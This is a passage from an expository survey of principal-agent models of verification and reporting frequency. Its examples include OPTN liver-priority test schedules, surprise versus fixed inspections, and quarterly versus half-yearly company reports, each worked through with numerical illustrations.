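At the other extreme, suppose that a test costs each party 0.45, so the effective costs are 0.90. No clinic would run a test even for an 80 percent chance of priority. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez conclude that OPTN should never request a test and should grant priority only if free evidence in period 2 is good. Never requesting a test makes sense here, but granting priority only on good free evidence is not always the best decision rule.

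| Decision rule without any requests | OPTN's payoff |
|---|---|
| Priority only after good evidence in period 2 | 0.66 |
| Priority for everyone | 0.68 |
| Priority after good evidence in either period | 0.74 |

The last rule does better because it uses good news from period 1, after which there is still an 80 percent chance that the patient is urgent. The rule rewards early good reports, but an early test would raise the clinic's chance of priority by only 24 percentage points, too little to justify a cost of 0.45.

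If evidence never arrived by chance, OPTN could keep its original schedule at intermediate costs too. An early report would prove that the clinic had tested without a request, so OPTN could refuse priority to anyone who sent one. But when evidence can arrive by chance, this threat would also penalize clinics for useful early reports that didn't come from unrequested testing.

### Many patients and a limited number of livers

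Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez extend the model to a very large population of patients competing for a fixed supply of livers. They assume that patients' conditions are independent, that clinics in the same position act alike, and that OPTN treats patients with the same reports identically. They also assume that no negligible group of patients can change the rules for everyone else. Each clinic can then predict exactly what each possible report will lead to, so the problem reduces to one clinic and one patient.

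The reduction does not remove the shortage, however. In the running example, the best schedule gives priority to 67 of every 100 patients. If there are only 30 livers for those 100 patients, OPTN can't carry out this schedule, and the one-patient solution does not show how to ration the livers among the 67.

The reduction also fails when a few candidates compete for one prize, as in the job-slot model of Ben-Porath and colleagues, because one candidate's result then affects whether another's is worth requesting. If the departments in that model differ, the dean may wait to ask those with higher costs and add a fixed bonus to the value they prove, so that producing evidence is still worthwhile for them. OPTN's problem resembles both models, since the national list is long but each liver goes to one patient.

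### How much depends on the assumptions

The model has two periods and a known decision date, which is why OPTN never needs a test in period 1. In practice, a liver can arrive on any day, so OPTN always needs reasonably current results. The model supports asking again after good news but doesn't determine how soon OPTN should ask. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez leave longer horizons and random organ arrivals to future work.

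The assumption of perfect tests matters because a perfect second test makes the first irrelevant, so an early good result has no value. Suppose instead that each test in the running example is right only 75 percent of the time. If a bad result follows silence, the patient is urgent with probability 0.41, and OPTN refuses priority. If a bad result follows a good early one, the probability is 0.51, and OPTN grants priority. The clinic therefore has a reason to seek an early result.

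*Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver Disease (MELD) diagnostics* (Hunold, Berg and colleagues, 2021) examines 7,270 MELD scores from a system in Leipzig in which laboratory physicians calculate and validate them. Such checks can catch a faulty calculation, but a brief infection can still produce a correctly calculated score that misrepresents the patient's longer-term need.

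The model also rules out random requests and decisions. This lowers OPTN's payoff, most of all when OPTN would like to stop asking after good news but a guaranteed approval would tempt clinics to test early. Suppose that ρ is 0.8, μ₀ is 0.7 and free evidence arrives with probability 0.2, while a test costs the clinic 0.24 and OPTN 0.28. Asking again after every good report gives OPTN a payoff of 0.727. If OPTN instead makes another request to a random 10.4 percent of clinics with good reports and approves the rest, its payoff is 0.737, because a small risk of another request is enough to make the early test unprofitable.

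Payments might serve a similar purpose. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) studies a case where the principal can pay the agent but the agent can conceal his findings. If the agent is indifferent to risk and learns nothing new about his future payments as the project continues, randomizing them does not help, because only their average matters. A payment can be any size, but OPTN can only grant or refuse a liver, so it needs a lottery to offer anything in between. Ben-Porath and colleagues also exclude payments, partly because the department willing to pay the most for a job slot may not be the one that would use it best.

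Finally, OPTN must refuse priority when a requested result doesn't arrive. In the model this never harms an obedient clinic, because the clinic can always test. But if no evidence of any kind reached the clinic in one requested case in ten, OPTN would refuse 6.6 urgent patients in every 100 for that reason alone under the new schedule, compared with 3.4 under the original schedule with honest clinics. The number is higher under the new schedule because OPTN requests results more often.

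### Comparison with the liver rules

As described earlier, US clinics must renew higher scores more often. OPTN sets these limits for adults:

| Score at the last report | New results due every | Maximum age of the blood values when reported |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or more | 7 days | 2 days |
| 19 to 24 | 30 days | 7 days |
| 11 to 18 | 90 days | 14 days |
| 10 or less | 365 days | 30 days |

*Policies*, a list of rule changes kept by HRSA, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, shows no change to this schedule between July 2023 and November 2025.

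The pattern resembles the model's recommendation because a high score is good news for a clinic that wants a liver. But it doesn't show that OPTN was trying to prevent manipulation. Very sick patients can deteriorate quickly and are more likely to be offered the next liver, so OPTN would want their results more often even if it trusted every clinic.

The intervals depend on the level of the score, not on how it has changed. A patient whose score jumps from 12 to 18 stays in the 90-day group, so a clinic that catches a brief peak can benefit from it for up to three months. A clinic that expects a quick recovery may also gain more from a score of 24, which can last 30 days, than from a score of 25, which can last only seven.

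Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez suggest shortening the interval after a result that raises a patient's priority. For instance, OPTN could ask for new results two weeks after a patient's score jumps from 12 to 18, but leave a patient with a steady score of 18 on the 90-day schedule. The model supports a shorter interval after a jump, but OPTN would need data on how long such rises last to set its length.

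A shorter interval would also need an effective penalty for missing deadlines. As the comparison with Eurotransplant showed, a clinic under the current US rule can do better by missing a deadline than by reporting a large improvement. In the model, missing a deadline leads to refusal of priority, so it has no such advantage.

### Is it fair to ask more of those with good reports?

In this setting, "good reports" come from the sickest patients, so the schedule requires more travel and blood tests from the people least able to manage them. Sandhu and Goldberg, in *Update on Organ Allocation and Liver Transplantation*, list utility, equity and priority for the sickest among the core principles for allocating scarce organs. Extra requests help direct livers to the patients who need them most, but those patients can lose their place if they miss a request.

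The burden looks smaller when compared with testing under the original schedule. In the running example, clinics would test 90 patients early under the new schedule and all 100 under the original. Under the original, they would also obtain priority for 16 patients who no longer needed it, at the expense of others on the list. Silberhumer and colleagues found that clinics already score the sickest patients most often.

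Exempt patients risk being wrongly refused. Clinics report bad evidence for ten of every 100 patients. Two of those ten become urgent again, but free evidence reveals only one of them. The other is the only urgent patient OPTN wrongly refuses. His clinic could have tested him, but the chance of success was too low to justify the cost.

A more serious problem is that testing costs more for some patients than for others. Suppose one patient lives far from the clinic, so his test costs 0.36 instead of 0.12. The effective cost is then 0.72, which is more than his 68 percent chance of being urgent when neither he nor the clinic has any early evidence. The clinic therefore won't run the requested test, and he loses priority unless free evidence shows that he is urgent. A nearby patient with the same medical history would be tested and would probably keep priority.

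OPTN could reduce this inequality by paying for travel or arranging blood tests near the patient's home. It should subsidize only the tests it requests, because making other tests cheaper would encourage clinics to test unasked in search of good results. It could also count more of the patient's burden in its own cost k, as Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez allow. A higher k makes another request less attractive, but approving without one works only if clinics would not test early to get the good report.

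Requests could also target the rises in score that are least likely to last. Jamme and colleagues note that acute complications often cause rapid surges in the score, while a gradual increase usually reflects progressive liver failure. In the model, another request is worth more when persistence is low, so a sudden surge is a better reason to ask again soon than a slow climb to the same score. But asking again soon would conflict with Jamme and colleagues' suggestion to hold the score steady after a peak to protect patients who must recover before they can have a transplant.

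## How often should requests come, and should they be predictable?

The two-period liver model has a single decision date, so it can show that OPTN should ask again after good news but not how soon. Models with longer horizons cover how often to ask and whether the agent should know the date in advance. In several of them, a regulator inspects a firm herself, so not all their results apply to evidence that the agent supplies.

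### A report every period or one at the end

In *When to ask for an update*, Chen and Oliver (2023) consider a principal who must accept or reject a project whose value depends on two aspects. In each period, an agent may learn the value of one aspect. He can conceal what he learns but can't misstate it. He is biased toward acceptance, but he may not want every project accepted. The principal can require a report every period or only at the end.

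Suppose a company is deciding whether to launch a product, and a manager studies its engineering first and then its market. Each aspect has a 0.8 probability of being good. A good aspect adds 2 to the product's value, and a bad one subtracts 3. Without evidence, the expected value is 2, so the company would launch. The manager gains an extra 1.5 from any launch. He learns about the engineering half the time. If reports are due every period, he must report a result when he gets it or not at all.

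If the engineering is bad and the market is unknown, the expected value is −2, and even the manager would rather cancel. If the engineering is bad and the market is good, the value is −1, so the company would cancel but the manager would launch.

Of 100 products, the manager learns early that ten have bad engineering. The table shows what happens to those ten.

| Chance that he learns about the market | Reports due | What he does with the bad news | Products launched | Company's loss |
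|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Every period | Reports it at once | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | At the end | Hides it if he knows the market is good | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | Every period | Hides it | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 80% | At the end | Hides it if he knows the market is good | 6.4 | 6.4 |

If he probably won't learn anything more, he reports the bad engineering result at once, because hiding it risks a launch that he doesn't want either. If he waited until the end, he would sometimes know that the market was good, and would hide the result. But if he expects to learn about the market, he keeps quiet in the first period, because he can still stop the launch later by reporting a bad market. In two of the ten cases he then learns nothing about the market, and the company launches a product that both of them would have canceled.

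Chen and Oliver find the same pattern when the project looks good enough at the outset. Frequent reports are better if the agent is unlikely to learn much later and his interests are close to the principal's, and a single report is better if he is likely to learn more. They also find that conditional delegation, which lets the agent decide in some circumstances, has the benefits of both. If the principal would reject the project without evidence, the frequency makes no difference under certain conditions. The principal then rejects the project when the agent stays silent, so the agent can hide early bad news without risking an acceptance he doesn't want.

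A clinic that wants priority for every patient never runs that risk either, so more frequent reports of this kind would not make it admit that a patient has recovered. The agent in this model can always say that he has learned nothing, whereas OPTN's requests require a test result. Still, Frug (2019) finds in *On Strategic Transmission of Gradually Arriving Information* that reporting along the way can help even when the principal can't verify anything the agent says.

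### Fixed dates and surprise inspections

A principal who inspects for herself doesn't have to worry about withheld results, but the agent can prepare for an inspection he expects. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a firm that earns more when the public thinks its quality is high. Quality changes at random moments, and the firm's hidden effort affects whether each change is for the better. A regulator pays for inspections, each of which publicly reveals the firm's current quality.

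Suppose that chance redraws the firm's quality at a rate of 0.9 per year, and that more effort makes a high draw more likely. The firm discounts the future at 10 percent a year. Effort earns nothing until an inspection reveals its result, and by then chance may have redrawn the quality again. If the next inspection is τ years away, the gain from a unit of effort is

0.9e^(−τ)

Suppose that a unit of effort costs 0.45. The table compares three inspection policies.

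| Time since the last inspection | Gain if inspections come every 12 months | Gain if they come every 8.3 months | Gain if they come at random, once a year on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 months | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 8 months | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.45 |

With a fixed inspection every 12 months, the firm makes no effort for almost four months after each one. The regulator can prevent this by inspecting every 8.3 months, but the firm then has more incentive than it needs for most of the cycle. Random inspections keep the incentive constant, so one a year on average is enough, compared with 1.44 a year on fixed dates.

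But random inspections are a poor way to learn about quality. About 8 percent of them would come within a month of the previous one. If a firm making full effort is as likely to draw high quality as low, the chance that its quality has changed by then is less than 4 percent. A regulator who wants the information for its own sake would rather wait until a change is more likely.

Varas and colleagues prove that the best policy for a regulator who wants both effort and information has a simple form. After an inspection, the firm gets a "holiday" of fixed length. When it ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest in a pool from which she draws at random. In the example, these versions all give the firm just enough incentive:

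| Length of the holiday | Share of firms she inspects when it ends | Average inspections per firm per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.00 |
| 3 months | 28% | 1.04 |
| 6 months | 65% | 1.17 |
| 8.3 months | 100% | 1.44 |

A three-month holiday from inspections avoids the least informative ones and requires only 4 percent more inspections overall. The regulator should use only random inspections if information is valuable to her only for motivating the firm. Fixed dates tend to be best when the firm needs little motivation. Varas and colleagues give restaurant hygiene as a case for surprise visits and aircraft safety checks as a case for a fixed schedule.

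Fixed inspection dates can be better than random ones even when the only purpose of inspections is to motivate the agent. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023), an agent works on a project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown, and the principal fires him if an inspection shows that he has shirked. Ball and Knoepfle find that inspections should be periodic if work mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and random if it mainly delays breakdowns.

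Shirking changes how long a project lasts. Suppose that an entrepreneur's project ends at a rate of 1 per year if he works and 0.25 if he shirks, because breakthroughs take work. For a machine operator, the rates are reversed, because carelessness causes accidents. The principal can inspect on a fixed date, or toss a coin to choose between an early date and a late one. If the agent works, his project has a 50 percent chance of lasting until the inspection under either plan, so the two plans have the same expected cost.

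| Agent | Fixed date | Random date | Chance that a fixed date catches a shirker | Chance that a random date does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneur | 8 months | 1 or 28 months | 84% | 77% |
| Machine operator | 2.8 years | 5 months or 9 years | 6% | 33% |

The principal can wait to check on an idle entrepreneur, who will probably still be there in eight months. But only the chance of an early inspection deters a careless operator, because he will probably have had his accident long before a late one.

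### What carries over to evidence from the agent

An inspector can see the agent's state without the agent's cooperation, but a request reveals it only if the agent can comply and loses by ignoring the request. The two settings also differ in what the agent controls. The firm's effort changes its quality, while a clinic mostly chooses when to measure a patient's condition, although some treatment decisions, such as dialysis, also affect the score.

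Unannounced requests can still limit the clinic's choice of when to test. Suppose that a patient's readings are high on one day in five, independently from day to day. A clinic that knows the deadline and can test on any of the five days before it could stop at the first high reading, so it would have a 67 percent chance of having one to report. If OPTN instead told the clinic to test that same day, the chance would be 20 percent. But a patient who has to travel needs some notice, which would give the clinic back some of its choice.

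Evidence from another kind of enforcement also suggests that agents exploit predictable schedules. In a field experiment with fish vendors, *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) found that hiding was about 3.5 times as common when inspectors came often and predictably as it was under the other arrangements.

But random requests would not shorten the benefit of a brief peak. Suppose a clinic reports a peak and the patient recovers two weeks later. With a fixed 90-day deadline, OPTN learns of the recovery 76 days after it happens. If requests come at random, once every 90 days on average, the expected delay is 90 days, because the expected wait for the next request doesn't depend on how much time has already passed. A clinic could also keep testing unprompted and submit high readings, whether or not it knew the date of the next request. So OPTN would still need to ask again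 soon after a high reading, and random requests could at most keep the clinic from choosing the exact day of a requested test.

In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) study an agent who works to stay in compliance with a rule and can report his own failures, and a principal who can check only through costly inspections. They find that fixed, periodic inspections achieve the most compliance, and that the principal suspends them while the agent admits to being out of compliance. Similarly, in the two-period liver schedule, OPTN makes no further request after a clinic reports a recovery. In both cases the agent has already admitted what a check is meant to uncover.

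### When the principal also chooses when to stop

The liver model has a fixed decision date. If the principal can instead decide at any time, the prospect of a later decision in the agent's favor can replace some of the checking.

*The Dynamics of Verification when Searching for Quality* (Li and Libgober, 2026) uses the example of a chief executive looking for a company to acquire. He finds one target per period and sees whether it is good or poor. He wants to acquire a target of either quality, while the board wants a good one. The board can check a target's quality at a cost and can make only one acquisition.

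When checks are cheap enough and the time horizon is long, the board's best rule has a deadline. Before the deadline, the board buys only targets that the executive says are good, and it checks some of those claims at random. If it catches him in a lie, it never buys anything. At the deadline, it buys whatever target he has, even a poor one.

Let q be the chance that a target is good, h and l the values of a good and a poor target, and v = qh + (1 − q)l the average value. Let c be the cost of a check and δ the value today of 1 next period. The deadline is then the following number of periods, rounded up:

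(1 − q)(δv − l) / [qc(1 − δ)]

With q = 0.2, h = 1, l = 0, c = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, this gives 6.4, so the deadline is period 7. Halving the cost of a check would move the deadline to period 13, because the board could then be choosier.

An executive with a poor target can admit it and wait, or lie and risk a check. If a deal is worth 1 to him, the board has to check just often enough to make lying and admitting it equally attractive.

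| Period | Value to the executive of admitting that the target is poor | Chance that the board checks a "good" target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 52% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.54 | 46% |
| 4 | 0.59 | 41% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 6 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 7 (deadline) | Does not arise | 0% |

As the deadline approaches, a guaranteed deal gets closer, so the executive has more to lose from lying and the board needs fewer checks. In exchange, the board accepts a poor target in the 21 percent of searches that find nothing good in any of the seven periods.

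The pattern can reverse if time is short and a poor target would do serious damage. Suppose there are only three periods and the board will never knowingly buy a poor target. In the last period, an executive with a poor target gets nothing by admitting it, so the board must check every claim. One period earlier, he may still find a good target, so the board needs to check only 84 percent of the time, and in the first period only 74 percent.

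If a check costs more than a good target is worth, the board starts checking claims only later. Until then, it discourages lies by sometimes rejecting a target that the executive says is good and ending the search. All these rules require commitment, since a board that caught a lie might prefer to let the executive keep searching. Li and Libgober find that checks still become less frequent over time in versions with weaker commitment, though the probabilities change.

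When the principal cannot verify the agent's reports, she can use delay instead. In *Delegating Learning* (Escobar and Zhang, 2020), the agent learns privately whether an investment is good. He would lose from a bad one, but he is more eager to invest than the principal. If she invested as soon as he reported good news, he would report it before he had any. She therefore waits after a good report, and waits less the later it comes. If a report today leads to investment in 5 days and a report tomorrow leads to investment 4.5 days after that report, another day of learning delays the investment by only half a day. Good projects start late under this rule, and verifiable evidence can help her avoid that delay.

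### Fewer checks for a good record

The board deals with one acquisition, but many principals rely on the same agent for years. In *Trust with Evidence*, Ahmadzadeh (2026) considers a visa officer who must work to find out whether each applicant qualifies. He may also prefer one decision, such as approval, whatever the facts. His wage is fixed, but the immigration authority can ask to see the evidence behind a decision, let him decide some cases without studying them, or fire him.

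This model is closer to the liver case than the inspection models are, because the officer supplies the evidence himself and has any only if he did the work. The authority fires him if he can't show evidence.

Suppose first that he has no bias, and that the authority promises to let him stop working and keep his full pay after he passes a certain number of checks. With a wage of 1 per period, an effort cost of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, Ahmadzadeh's formulas give the lowest probability of a check at which he keeps working.

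| Checks he still has to pass | Chance of a check each period |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 9.7% |
| 4 | 10.4% |
| He can never stop | 11.1% |

The closer the officer is to the promised reward, the more he would lose if he were fired, so the authority can check him less often. The promise reduces the number of checks in every period before he stops working, while the authority loses his work only at the end. Ahmadzadeh calls this accumulation of savings "snowballing" and finds that a lighter workload is always worth offering, however little the checks cost. If they cost very little, the officer has to pass more of them before he gets the lighter workload.

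An authority that can't commit would fire an officer who had permanently stopped working. It can still offer him a lighter workload for a while, as long as he returns to full work often enough to be worth keeping.

If the officer is biased toward approval, the authority checks approvals more often than rejections. OPTN's best schedule also requires more evidence after the report the agent prefers. If the officer's bias is large compared with the burden of his effort, he can eventually lose his job after a long run of approvals that happen to go unchecked, even if every one was correct. This threat lets the authority check less often, but it harms an honest officer who gets an unusual run of qualified applicants.

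OPTN could apply the idea by sending fewer requests to clinics whose earlier results held up when checked. But a lighter load mainly saves the officer effort, while fewer requests would also give a clinic more freedom to choose its test dates. Also, unlike firing the officer, lowering a score hurts the patient rather than whoever broke the rule.

### Quarterly or half-yearly company reports?

Companies face the same question about how often to report. The United States has moved from requiring annual reports to requiring half-yearly and then quarterly ones. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez note that the Securities and Exchange Commission also lets companies disclose information voluntarily between required filings.

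The case for quarterly reports is that information goes out of date. In the earlier founder example, demand switched between strong and weak at a rate of 0.5 per year in each direction. An investor who relied only on accurate company reports would be wrong about current demand 6 percent of the time if they came quarterly and 11 percent if they came half-yearly. Voluntary disclosure would correct some of these errors, but because managers tend to delay bad news, longer gaps between reports would probably leave investors too optimistic about some companies for longer.

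The case against quarterly reports is that they may change how companies invest. *Dynamic Information Acquisition and Optimal Disclosure Frequency* (Lee and Marinovic, 2023) describes work by Gigler and colleagues (2014) showing that frequent reports can create share-price pressure that leads managers to favor short-term investments. Suppose a manager can spend 3 on research in January that will bring in 5 in May. A half-yearly report in June would show a gain of 2. A quarterly report in March would show only the expense, and investors who couldn't tell the expense from weak sales would lower the share price. A manager who cared enough about the price in March would skip the research.

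Lee and Marinovic also let the manager choose how hard to look for information. In their model, a company's value is either high or low, and the manager may learn which by chance or can pay to learn it sooner. He discloses good news at once and hides bad news until the next required report, when he must reveal anything he knows.

In one of their illustrations, investors start with a belief of 0.85 that the value is high. News reaches the manager at a rate of 0.1 per period, or 0.35 if he pays to look for it. After five periods of silence, the share price would be 0.77 if investors thought he had not been looking and 0.50 if they thought he had. At first he doesn't look, because the price is close to his own belief. Once silence has lowered the price enough, he pays to look for good news that would restore it.

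He stops looking shortly before a required report. If he has learned nothing by then, the report clears him of suspicion and the price returns to 0.85. He would have to reveal anything he found, so he has almost nothing to gain on average from looking, just like the seller under a duty to disclose.

Frequent reports therefore save money on searches but can leave investors with less information, which may also discourage managers from investing in quality. If investors can't see whether a manager has invested, he gains from doing so only if they later learn that the quality is high. Lee and Marinovic find that less frequent reports are better when the regulator cares mainly about investment, and more frequent ones when she cares mainly about the cost of searching. When she weighs both, reports should be frequent if investing is very cheap or very expensive, because investors can then guess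 fairly well whether the company has done it. If the cost of investing is in between, reports should be less frequent.

None of this settles whether companies should report every three months or every six. In Lee and Marinovic's model, the company's value never changes after the initial investment, so information doesn't go out of date, and the model omits the main advantage of quarterly reports. The choice depends on how much useful investment quarterly reports prevent and how much longer companies would hide bad news without them. An effective duty to disclose important bad news promptly would weaken the case for quarterly reports, because bad news is what companies leave out when disclosure is voluntary.
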